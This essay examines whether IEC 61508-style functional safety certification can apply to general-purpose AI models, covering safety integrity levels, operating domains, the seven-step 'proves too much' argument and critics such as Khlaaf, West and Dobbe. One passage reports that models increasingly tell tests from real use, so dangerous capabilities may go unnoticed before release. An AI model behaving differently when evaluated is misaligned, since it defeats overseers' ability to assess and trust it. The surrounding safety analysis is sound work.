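# Does requiring IEC 61508-style certification rule out deploying general-purpose AI models?

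## What functional safety certification requires and what a general-purpose model lacks

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. It covers, for example, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and committees drew on it when they wrote the safety standards for process plant, machinery and railway software. Certification is an independent body's finding that a product or system meets a named standard for a stated use. *Understanding IEC 61508* (Gofore, 2025) gives the TÜVs, the German technical inspection companies, as examples of such bodies.

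A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of tasks and has no single fixed use. Some safety engineers want these models to meet the assurance standards that govern reactors, railways and aircraft. Others reply that nobody can certify a model that has no defined function, operating domain or specification, so requiring certification would amount to banning them. Judging that reply requires some knowledge of how engineers certify a system, and the example of a small device can show most of the process.

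### A pressure trip

In a vessel that holds gas under pressure, an ordinary controller keeps the pressure at its intended level. A separate protective system, in its simplest form, consists of a pressure sensor, a programmable safety controller and a shutdown valve (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2024). When the pressure reading passes a set limit, the safety controller closes the valve. Closing the valve at that limit is a safety function, which is a specific action that brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there.

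Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly when needed. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* gives the formal definition from Part 4 of IEC 61508. A thicker vessel wall would also make a plant safer, but this isn't functional safety because the wall doesn't depend on a control system to hold.

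In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, defines the remaining terms for an AI audience. A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to do harm, here excess pressure. Risk combines how likely the hazard is with how bad the result would be. A system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform within specified limits. This definition of failure applies only if somebody has required a function and specified limits.

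Failures can be random or systematic. Random failures come from physical wear, such as a valve spring corroding or a sensor drifting with age, and engineers can estimate their rate from records of many similar parts. Systematic failures come from faults in design or specification. If an engineer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, every copy of the trip, including a new replacement, lets the pressure climb too far every time. Fitting a second identical trip helps protect against a corroded spring but not against the unit error. Software does not corrode, so its failures are systematic, and Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failure rates misses the design problems that cause the harm.

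### The lifecycle, in order

Engineers who work to IEC 61508 first describe the equipment and its surroundings, including the vessel, its contents, the ordinary controller, the people who work nearby and the conditions in which the plant runs. They then analyse hazards by asking how the pressure could rise too far (a blocked outlet, a stuck inlet valve, an operator's mistake), how often each cause is likely to arise, and what a rupture would do. Under the draft third edition, they also consider malevolent and unauthorised actions at this point.

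Next they decide how much risk is tolerable, often using a grid that plots likelihood against consequence. In one widely used version, a catastrophic event is unacceptable in any circumstances if its likelihood is "occasional", and acceptable as it stands only if its likelihood is "incredible". A plant may run the risks between those cells if reducing them further would cost more than the reduction is worth.

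The distance between the risk that the equipment poses and the risk that is tolerable is what the safety measures have to make up, and engineers share it out among them. A relief valve may take some of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the whole of it falls to the trip. The pressure would pass the limit about once in ten years (0.1 times a year), and the owner can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 5,000 years (0.0002 times a year). The largest tolerable probability that the trip fails when called on is then

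0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002,

or one failure in 500 demands.

That number determines the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades for how dependable a safety function must be. The standard has one scale for "low demand" functions, which are needed no more than once a year, and another for functions that act often or continuously.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
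|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip must have a probability of failure on demand of 0.002, so it is a SIL 2 function. On the hourly scale, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10⁵ hours, or about eleven years of running. The strictest end of SIL 4 is one in 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

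The figures suit hardware such as springs and sensors. For software, according to Khlaaf, engineers instead use more rigorous development methods as the SIL rises, on the theory that rigour keeps systematic faults out. The SIL belongs to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. According to a note in the draft scope of Part 1, in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* from BSI, the British standards body, the standard can apply to part of a safety function but provides no final SIL statement for that part.

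Once the level is set, engineers write the specification, a written statement of what the system must and must not do that others can check the system against. The contents list of the draft software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), places validation planning directly after the specification and before design, so developers must commit to a test before they have a product to fit it to. They then work through architecture, choice of programming language and tools, detailed design, code, module tests and integration tests.

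Verification checks the output of each stage against the requirements set in the previous stage. Validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements. After that, if anything is modified, engineers must return to whichever stage the change affects. If the owner later stores a different gas in the vessel, the trip may need a new hazard analysis even though its code hasn't changed.

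### The same steps with a general-purpose model

Suppose now that a developer brings a large language model to an assessor and asks for a certificate for the model itself.

The assessor first asks for a description of the equipment and its surroundings, which is hard to give for a general-purpose model. The trip's function can be stated in one sentence, but the model drafts letters, writes code, translates, answers medical questions and does whatever else its users think of. Khlaaf follows a definition of failure under which something can fail only with respect to a required function or specified limits. A user who wanted a correct dose and got a wrong one can say that the model failed, but the developer required nothing in particular, and so has no list of failures to count and no failure rate to compare with the table.

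A general-purpose model also lacks an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The term comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in city streets or in snow. Khlaaf argues that the lack of an ODD for general multi-modal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, has made their safety intractable to evaluate, because they have so many applications and therefore so many risks. She proposes defining an ODD for each use. She compares this to type certification in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

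Hazard analysis and tolerable risk also depend on how the system will be used. An invented number is harmless in a limerick but can kill someone if it appears in a dosing chart. Without a stated use, the analyst can estimate neither the severity of harm nor its likelihood, and has no tolerable risk to compare them with. The analyst therefore cannot work out how much risk reduction is needed, allocate safety functions or set a target SIL. Stating a use would solve much of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. Khlaaf notes that the failures of machine-learning models are novel and vary from run to run, and that nobody can yet quantify them as engineers quantify the failures of control and instrumentation systems.

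Then the specification. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give an example of what one can look like for a narrow AI system, an automatic emergency brake. Let S be the set of known safe states of the car and its surroundings, and EB the effect of the braking manoeuvre. The requirement is

EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that braking from any state in S must leave the car in S. Proving it is hard, and the car may meet states that nobody thought to consider. Still, an engineer can write the requirement down and a second engineer can look for a counterexample. For a model that accepts any text at all, nobody knows how to write the corresponding set of correct answers. Rueß and Burton list what present certification regimes presuppose: correct and complete specifications before operation, deterministic behaviour that engineers can test, and well-defined operating contexts. They hold that these assumptions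 already break down for AI systems such as the brake.

The rules that developers publish for how their models should behave could become part of a specification for some use, but they cannot replace hazard analysis. Khlaaf distinguishes system requirements, which state what the makers intend, from safety, which concerns the harm a system may do even while it meets its requirements. She counts "value alignment", the aim that an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values, as a requirement. A trip that meets its specification perfectly can still hurt someone if the specification overlooked a hazard, which is why engineers analyse hazards separately.

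Even if the developer had a specification, the assessor would next want to see how the design meets it. In the trip's code, a reviewer can find the line that compares the reading with the limit and trace it back to the requirement. A learned model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training produced and no engineer wrote. Khlaaf argues that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The techniques IEC 61508 recommends are based on the assumption that engineers can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. With a learned model, they can follow every technique and still not know how the result will behave.

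The techniques are still useful for the good deal of ordinary software that surrounds every model. Khlaaf cites a case in which an invalid numerical value ("not a number") led to uncontrolled acceleration, the sort of fault that careful coding and review address. For the model itself, she wrote in 2023, equivalents of static analysis (checking code without running it), formal verification and comprehensive testing did not yet exist or were still being developed. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still called it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses.

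Testing the model as a black box, without examining its design, can bound its failure rate only if the tester draws demands in the proportions in which real use will produce them, and the developer has not stated what that use will be. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it gets through *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.002, the figure for the trip, a tester needs (0.998)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 1,500 demands without a failure. A language model could answer 1,500 test questions in an afternoon, but a perfect score on questions about chemistry would give no bound on failures in railway signalling. At the top of the hourly scale, the method also fails because it takes too long. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour at the same confidence takes some 300 million hours, or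 34,000 years on one machine.

The last stage is control of changes. A certificate applies to a specific version, but developers retrain, fine-tune and replace models. Retraining can shift behaviour in ways unrelated to the reason for the change, so an engineer cannot confine the re-examination to one module. This gap is the easiest to close, because a developer can freeze a version and promise to keep it available, although known defects then remain until the next assessment.

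The model lacks a defined function, an ODD and a hazard analysis because it is general-purpose, and a narrower product would not have these gaps. Reviewers cannot trace its design because the design is learned, which is also true of a small neural network with one job. Rueß and Burton's doubts about specification and testability apply even to the emergency brake they discuss, which is a narrow system.

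### The entry on artificial intelligence in Table A.2

A shorter argument is that IEC 61508 already explicitly advises against AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) cites row 5 of Table A.2 in Part 3, the software part, which lists AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The paper attributes this entry to the properties that AI may put at risk, including correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. It concludes that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and it describes the same rigidity in the related standards for railways, process plant and machinery. The chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, reads the row the same way and adds that the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI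 at SIL 1.

The row appears to be much narrower than this. Its full title, as functional safety engineers generally cite it, is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". Clause C.3.9 of Part 7, the standard's catalogue of techniques, describes it. Analog Devices quotes a sentence from that clause about AI that supports "supervisory actions" in diverse channels of a system. In the edition of Part 7 that India adopted, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), section C.3 covers architecture design and opens with fault detection and diagnosis, error-correcting codes and failure assertion programming. These are all ways for a running system to detect and handle its own faults. The AI technique belongs with them because it uses AI to diagnose and correct faults during operation, which is different from using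 a neural network to read a camera image or a language model to advise an operator.

The text of IEC 61508 also does not prohibit techniques it rates "not recommended". Under Annex A of Part 3, a developer who uses one should explain why during safety planning and agree the reasons with the assessor. That is a real burden, and in a conservative industry it may well work as a ban, which is perhaps all that Sovrano and Masetti mean by "practically".

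So row 5 doesn't show that IEC 61508 forbids machine learning, and it has even less to do with general-purpose models, which nobody had in mind in 2010. But this does little to help those who want to use such models. Under the standard, safety software of every kind is expected to have the properties that Sovrano and Masetti list, so the developer of a language model would have to show them even without row 5. The lifecycle is a more serious obstacle.

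### The third edition

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published Part 1 of the current second edition of IEC 61508 on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). A third edition is in development. The IEC circulated a draft of the software part for voting in February 2025 and registered its final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, a British group whose members help to revise the standard, expects the new edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

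The new text does address AI, mostly by referring to other documents. The list of changes to Part 1 includes a clarification of scope on artificial intelligence, under the name "software technology class". The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sorts AI technology by how far existing safety methods can cover it. In the draft scope of Part 1 that BSI released for comment, the standard applies as it stands to class I algorithms, but applies to class II only in combination with further requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope has no corresponding provision for class III, for which nobody has identified adequate methods. A note adds only that the concept of a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs such software.

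It is less clear whether row 5 of Table A.2 will change. The list of changes to Part 3 (IEC, 2026) includes new requirements on regression testing and software tools but nothing on AI. The annex on selecting techniques, which contains Table A.2, remains binding in the 2025 draft.

Class II will therefore depend mostly on TS 22440. According to its scope in BSI, the document is for developers who build AI into safety functions, and it includes specific details on machine learning. Its third part is to contain examples of application, which an engineer with a product would probably consult first. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of that part in April 2026.

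## The argument that the demand for certification proves too much

If developers may not release a general-purpose model without a certificate, they will never release one, because the assessor gets stuck at the first stage of the lifecycle. To someone who used such a model this morning to fix a spreadsheet formula, this may look like a good reason to drop the demand. Spelled out in full, the reply goes:

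1. To certify something under an established functional safety standard, an assessor needs a defined function, an ODD and a specification.
2. A general-purpose model has none of these.
3. So no assessor can certify a general-purpose model under any established standard.
4. The demand makes certification a condition of deployment.
5. So under the demand nobody may deploy a general-purpose model for any purpose.
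6. Some deployments of general-purpose models are plainly acceptable.
7. So the demand is mistaken.

This seven-step version is a reconstruction. Many people hold some of the steps, but nobody seems to have published all seven as a single argument, and several of the people whose premises it uses reject its conclusion.

### Where the steps come from

Steps 1 to 3 mostly come from people who want more assurance for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI, takes aviation as its model. Under the aircraft software standard DO-178, developers must show by measurement that a system does its intended job in every condition they can foresee, and for flight control the probability of failure may not exceed 10⁻⁹ an hour. To show this, someone must first state the job and the conditions. Part of step 2 is Khlaaf's point that general-purpose models have no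 operational design domain (ODD).

The closest match to the whole argument is a discussion on the forum LessWrong under the post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. According to the post, verification only makes sense if a system has requirements it could fail to meet. A manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a given load, time and temperature range, and a test can then show that the rod falls short. Nobody has a comparable rating or test for language models. This matches steps 1 to 3, but the author then draws the opposite conclusion, that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what it is safe for, checking it against a relevant standard and telling people not to use it for anything else.

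Steps 6 and 7 appear in the comments. One commenter finds the requirement "too stringent", pointing out that a simple web page would also fail this test, though nobody would call it unsafe. Another argues that standards for AI are impossible but also unnecessary, since engineering fields with standards drift into failure anyway. The author replies that this only shows that standards are insufficient, which seems right, since standards can reduce failures without eliminating them.

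### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God must exist because God is the greatest being anyone can conceive of, and a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't. The monk Gaunilo showed that this argument had a faulty step, without identifying the step, by replying that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists.

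Gaunilo's reply only works on people who agree that there is no such island. The charge that an argument proves too much always depends on both sides agreeing that the further conclusion is absurd, and anyone who accepts that conclusion can keep the argument.

Strictly, only an argument can prove too much, and "certify these models" is a demand, so the charge has to apply to the reasoning behind it. That reasoning is presumably something like "a system might kill people, nobody has shown that it won't, and nobody should deploy it until somebody has." The complaint is that this would rule out using a model to write limericks just as much as using one to run a reactor.

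The demand for certification might also rule out relying on people. Les Chambers, an engineer, objected to a language model steering a car at speed because nobody had prescribed a way to measure such a model's integrity, its developers did not understand how it worked, and they had written no specification to validate it against. In *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, a message to the System Safety mailing list, Jones (2025) answered each complaint with the same sentence: "The same can be said about humans."

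This argument works well against the view that engineers must understand a component's internals before they rely on it. It works less well against certification, because states examine each human driver on a particular task and license them only for that task. Drivers also make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a model has the same systematic faults, like the pressure trips with the wrong unit. More awkwardly for safety engineers, Jones notes that many rules in traffic engineering have no research behind them, and he suspects that software engineering is no better. If he is right, a certificate may be worth less than the people demanding it suppose, though the same would be true of a certificate for a pressure trip.

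### What a defender of the demand can deny

Step 4 is the easiest to deny, since few safety engineers seem to want certification for a model that is used to write limericks. Ladkin (2023), in *Elephants, dinosaurs and integrating the VLA model*, gives a typical version of the demand. He writes that in the UK and Australia, anyone who develops or deploys a safety-related system must make its risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The way to do this, which the UK regulator accepts, is to follow IEC 61508 and any functional safety standards for the sector.

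This is narrower than step 4 because it covers only safety-related systems and asks developers to follow a standard, which is not quite the same as holding a certificate. If this is the demand, step 5 becomes "nobody may deploy a general-purpose model for any safety-related purpose". Step 6 must then become the claim that some safety-related deployments are plainly acceptable, which is much harder to establish. People who believe it usually have in mind a narrow use with a human checking the output, and somebody could write a specification for a use like that.

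A defender who really wants every model certified has to deny step 6 in its original form, and on its face this looks hopeless. Step 6 needs only one acceptable deployment, and the spreadsheet formula seems to be one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week, and reports useful applications in healthcare, research and education, though popularity does not make a product acceptable, as leaded petrol shows.

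Janků, Reddel and colleagues give a reason to deny even this in *We have no science of safe AI*, a report from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. They argue that the safety bar should depend on what a model is capable of, even if its developer deploys it only in low-stakes settings or doesn't deploy it at all. They reject setting a separate bar for each use, high for medical diagnosis and low for spelling corrections, because the same model does both. They compare this to a pencil that could turn into a gun, which no theatre would let a visitor bring in.

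There is some evidence that a general-purpose model can be dangerous even when it is offered for a harmless use. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. A company that offers such a model to the public for spreadsheet work also makes it available to those novices. Step 6 is therefore less obvious than it seems for the most capable models. However, a small, weak language model is also a general-purpose model, and it is difficult to see what comparable danger it would pose. Step 6 therefore holds for at least some models, which is enough to defeat a demand that covers all of them.

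Step 1 is also open to challenge, because engineers certify some parts before anyone has chosen a use for them, including programmable safety controllers like the one in the pressure trip. Anyone who defends step 1 has to explain why a language model can't be certified the same way.

### Certifying the model and certifying the system

The demand discussed so far is to certify the model, which is different from certifying the system that uses it. The EU's AI Act, in a passage that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

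Suppose a hospital builds a language model into a tool that reads prescriptions and flags any dose above the maximum in the hospital's drug list. This tool has a function, its ODD is the set of wards, patients and prescription forms the hospital intends it for, and an engineer can write down what counts as a missed dose. An assessor can therefore begin the assessment, but may still refuse the certificate because nobody can trace the design of a learned component or because the supplier keeps replacing the model. If step 2 said "system" instead of "model", it would be false of this tool and the argument would fail. The argument works only if certification is demanded of the model itself, before anyone has decided what it is for.

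Whether the argument applies depends on whether somebody has fixed a use, and the legal line between models and systems doesn't quite match that distinction. A public chatbot is a system under the Act's wording because it has a user interface, but its function is no more defined than that of the model inside it. If Parliament required a certificate for every AI system, the seven steps would hold for the chatbot much as they did for the bare model.

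One of the LessWrong commenters takes the more radical view that, exotic worries aside, only applications of models can be unsafe, not models themselves. If so, a safety certificate for a model is a kind of category mistake, and the demand for one rests on a confusion rather than being too strict. Opponents of the demand might prefer this reply to the seven-step one because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about which deployments are acceptable. But the same commenter praises the tests that ARC, an outside research group, ran on GPT-4 for showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous. That is a safety finding about a model with no fixed use. It falls far short of a SIL, but it suggests that one can say something about the safety of a model alone.

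### Writing new standards

People who accept steps 1 to 3 disagree about what to do next. Many want new standards. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a survey of large models in the software of machines such as vehicles and robots, finds existing safety standards "not fully compatible" with these models, which is a much weaker claim than step 3. The survey recommends extending the standards or writing new regulatory frameworks, with recertification as the models change.

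The car industry has done something like this before. According to a message in *AI Hallucination Cases*, another thread on the System Safety list, carmakers decided that they could not adapt IEC 61508 to road vehicles, so they developed their own standard, ISO 26262. They treated the poor fit as a reason to write a different standard rather than go without one. The message, a reply to the suggestion that an industry might simply ignore the standards, also points out that even a homemade vehicle built from crates, wheels and an engine must pass inspection before anyone can drive it on a public road.

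Whether AI developers can follow them depends on why step 1 is true. Step 1 may only describe how existing standards happen to be written, in which case a new one could do without a defined function. Or it may be true because a certificate is a finding that a thing does what somebody required of it, in which case a new standard would have the same problem as the old ones. ISO 26262 doesn't settle which is right, because it was written for cars, whose function was already known.

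Janků and colleagues try to get round the gap with their capability-based bar, and they test it with a scheme from car safety that combines severity, exposure and controllability. They think the severity of harm from future models could be very large. They cannot estimate exposure, which they take to be the likelihood of failure, because nobody can predict well enough how a black box will behave. They also find no standard measure of controllability, which is how far a person can still correct or stop the system. A standard of this kind wouldn't need a defined use, but nobody could yet fill in two of its three inputs, and they conclude that there isn't enough information to set the bar.

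*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes another limit. A general AI standard can sort functions into classes such as prediction or generation and list the properties to measure in each, but it cannot set the tolerable level of error, because that differs between a clinic and a motorway. The paper proposes setting the thresholds in a separate profile for each sector. This seems sensible, but the equivalent of a SIL would then depend on the use, and the general part of the standard could not certify a general-purpose model by itself.

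Work on new guidance is nevertheless under way. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical report, which divides AI technology into three classes, has an annex on how far IEC 61508 applies. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects emerging practices for AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It organizes them by lifecycle stage so that standards bodies can use them, but acknowledges that agents blur the boundaries between stages.

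So anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 and still wants certificates should want new standards, if such standards are possible. None of this supports step 7, because a regulator could accept all of it and forbid deployment until the new standard arrives. Janków's group don't recommend carrying on as normal in the meantime either. They want developers to provide guarantees of safety before building more powerful systems. Until then, they propose liability for harm, monitoring of computing resources with the ability to shut a system down, and red lines around some kinds of system.

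### Relying on the companies' own frameworks

Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that no standard sets how much assurance is enough for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so developers have to work this out themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. One might conclude that they should serve until something better is available.

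The lack of a standard that sets the level of assurance doesn't imply that company frameworks should set it. Barrett and colleagues describe a problem that developers have, but they don't claim that developers should solve it alone, and they recommend that outsiders look for flaws in a developer's case. A regulator or an insurer could set the level instead. If nobody did, the model might not be deployed. The argument for company frameworks therefore needs another premise, that waiting would do more harm than deploying under them.

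The quality of the frameworks then matters a great deal. Companies might use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on safety cases, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) finds little clarity about what one would look like for a frontier model.

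Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of such a case. Its top claim was that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, on the ground that the model lacks the ability to help attackers. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent and *c* is the confidence in each, the confidence in the whole is *c*⁷, and to reach 95% one needs

*c* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993.

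So a developer needs 99.3% confidence in every component to reach a modest 95% overall, and that covers only a small part of the argument about one kind of harm. To reach 95% with a hundred such components, the developer would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such figures when the evidence includes guesses about the future, though they add that several separate arguments for the same claim might do better. Even a perfect case of this kind would not help the hospital, because a model that is useless to hackers can still miss an overdose.

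The wider evidence is not very reassuring either. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary. They also note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In a foreword to their report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature".

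The missing premise about the harm of waiting usually rests on competition. A careful company that stops because it can't make a strong safety case loses ground to less careful ones, along with any influence it had over them. This may be a good reason for one company to continue, but it is a poor reason for a legislature to let them all continue, because a law would also bind the rivals within its jurisdiction. The people who demand certification are mostly addressing regulators, so the argument from competition does little to answer them.

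### Regulating uses instead of models

This proposal fits steps 1 to 3 best, because choosing a use supplies much of what the assessor lacks. A regulator could require certification for the hospital's dose checker but not for the spreadsheet, without having to decide whether the model in both is safe.

But this hardly rebuts the demand for certification. The dose checker still has to pass certification, and Ladkin's version of the demand was always about safety-related systems. Anyone who argues from the seven steps that regulation should target uses gives up certifying the model but keeps certification for the cases that first worried the engineers.

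Regulation based on declared uses also has to account for undeclared ones. A patient can ask a general chatbot about a dose even if the developer never offered it as a medical device, and a regulator who looks only at declared uses will miss this. How well such regulation works depends largely on whether declaring a use on paper restricts what a model does in practice.

Certifying uses might also rule out more than it first appears to. Les Chambers, also in *AI Hallucination Cases*, thinks language models will inevitably replace conventional code in safety-critical systems. He worries that the safety frameworks engineers have spent fifty years building are becoming irrelevant because they assume conventional code. If he is right about the trend, keeping uncertifiable models out of safety-critical uses would block a large and growing part of what industry wants to build. Opponents could then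 repeat the seven steps with "safety-critical" added to each, and argue that this narrower ban also rules out too much. Some safety engineers and AI researchers would reply that the narrower ban is about right.

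## Critics who accept that uncertifiable models should not be used

Some critics accept that requiring certification would amount to a ban and support one, but they disagree about what it should cover. Several safety researchers would keep general-purpose models out of safety-critical uses, in which a failure could kill or injure people, but don't object to using them to write poems or make spreadsheets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, would keep a powerful model off the market altogether, even for uses like these, until its maker had shown it to be safe.

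Supporters of a ban on critical uses reject step 4 of the seven, that every deployment needs a certificate. At least for powerful models, supporters of a ban on release have to deny step 6, that some deployments are plainly acceptable.

### Risk thresholds from nuclear power

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, build the case for a ban on critical uses on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to develop the atomic bomb and then worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr asked how much risk a society will bear from a technology, and at what level of risk somebody must act. The second quantity is a risk threshold. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of the ordinary risks of daily life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces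 from natural hazards. (The passage that Khlaaf and West quote converts this target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ comes to 0.01.)

Starr also separated individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. He thought that democracies weigh both, while autocracies and military organisations give more weight to societal risk to protect themselves. He also thought that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to estimate the risk, and society's representatives decide how much of it to accept.

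Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both jobs. Governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable. Companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with looser standards of their own, which they justify by a race with China and by speculative threats to human existence. Starr worked during an actual arms race and did not loosen his thresholds on that account. Khlaaf and West conclude that safety-critical and defence systems must meet assurance standards tied to established thresholds, and that "foundation models are no exception". (Foundation model is another name for a general-purpose model.)

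If nobody has agreed on thresholds for AI, it is not obvious which threshold a language model fails to meet. For many uses, the threshold already set for the hazard can apply. A pressure vessel is just as dangerous whether a relay, a program or a language model closes the valve, so a model that took over the trip would have to meet the same target of one failure in 500 demands. This works less well for new uses, such as summarising intelligence for an officer, because no older machine did that job and there is no existing target to apply. Khlaaf and West want public bodies to set those thresholds by democratic deliberation, which they admit can take years or decades. They also want existing military standards to stay in force in the meantime, so in practice deployment of many models would have to wait.

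### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West also accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but replacing the methods behind it with vaguer ones. Their clearest example is the safety case. In engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a threshold somebody has already set. Khlaaf and West cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reverses this order by describing a robustness target "set based on a safety case". An engineer who did the same with the pressure trip might find that it fails once in 50 demands and then choose SIL 1 as the target because the trip already meets it.

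Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, this means staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf and West think this practice is closest to stress testing in engineering, and that testers can't know which outputs would be hazardous without knowing where the system will operate.

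Khlaaf and West also quote a speech in which US Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety". They reply that safety engineering is a large part of what makes power plants reliable, which seems right.

Loose use of the term "safety case" may lead an official to believe that a system has met a military standard when it has only met its developer's own. This doesn't make the model dangerous, but it is a reason to reject the evidence on offer. If the developer carries the burden of proof, rejecting the evidence is enough to block the deployment.

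Khlaaf and West argue that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and say less about how often the models fail. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings's point that war is full of situations nobody has met before. "Cannot" is a strong claim to base a ban on, and it may well not hold for every new model. But the argument does not depend on it. Even if a model copes with most unfamiliar situations, nobody can compare its failure rate with a threshold until that rate is known, and greater ability does not make it known.

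### Dobbe and the curse of flexibility

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology reaches a similar conclusion from system safety, which studies how accidents arise from machines, people and organisations acting together. He ends *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the first International AI Safety Report, by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

Part of his argument, following Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, is that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. He distinguishes this from reliability, which a single component can have. A reliable component can do harm, as when a government uses an accurate facial recognition system to find people it wants to persecute. An unreliable component can also be harmless. Weather models in aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots train for sudden changes and get fresh measurements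 in flight, so a bad forecast rarely leads to an accident.

By this reasoning, a "safe pressure sensor" is also an oxymoron, because nobody can say whether a sensor is safe without knowing what it is connected to. The oxymoron argument therefore can't show that general-purpose models are worse than other components. To argue that they are worse, Dobbe relies on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility.

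Physical materials limit what an engineer can build. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at one pressure and can't take on unrelated functions. But engineers can easily add a logging feature to a programmable controller, then remote access, then a patch for a fault that the remote access caused. Eventually the only limit is how much complexity they can understand, and they usually discover that they have passed it when something goes wrong. Under competitive pressure, they then tend to add another patch instead of redesigning the system. Dobbe quotes Leveson as saying that the most serious problems come when nobody understands "what the software should do or even what it should not do".

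Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Its developers didn't build it for a particular job, can't explain how it works, and correct it by adding layers such as filters and extra training on human feedback. The business plan also separates the people who build the model from the people who know the plant or hospital ward. Dobbe says that most serious software problems already involve outsourced development, because it creates this separation, and many companies building on the same purchased model would create much more of it.

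This argument is better than the one about the oxymoron because it is about generality itself, but it does not show that no general-purpose model could be part of a safe system. Dobbe himself accepts that an unreliable component can be tolerable if the rest of the system stops its errors from causing harm, and he gives the weather model as an example. His practical advice is therefore milder than his slogan. He says that for many safety-critical settings, it may be more logical to avoid general-purpose AI and build something simpler that engineers can analyse.

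### Military use and autonomous weapons

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) had already argued that armed forces might never get enough assurance from commercial models. They focused mostly on intelligence, surveillance and target selection, which all come before anyone fires a weapon.

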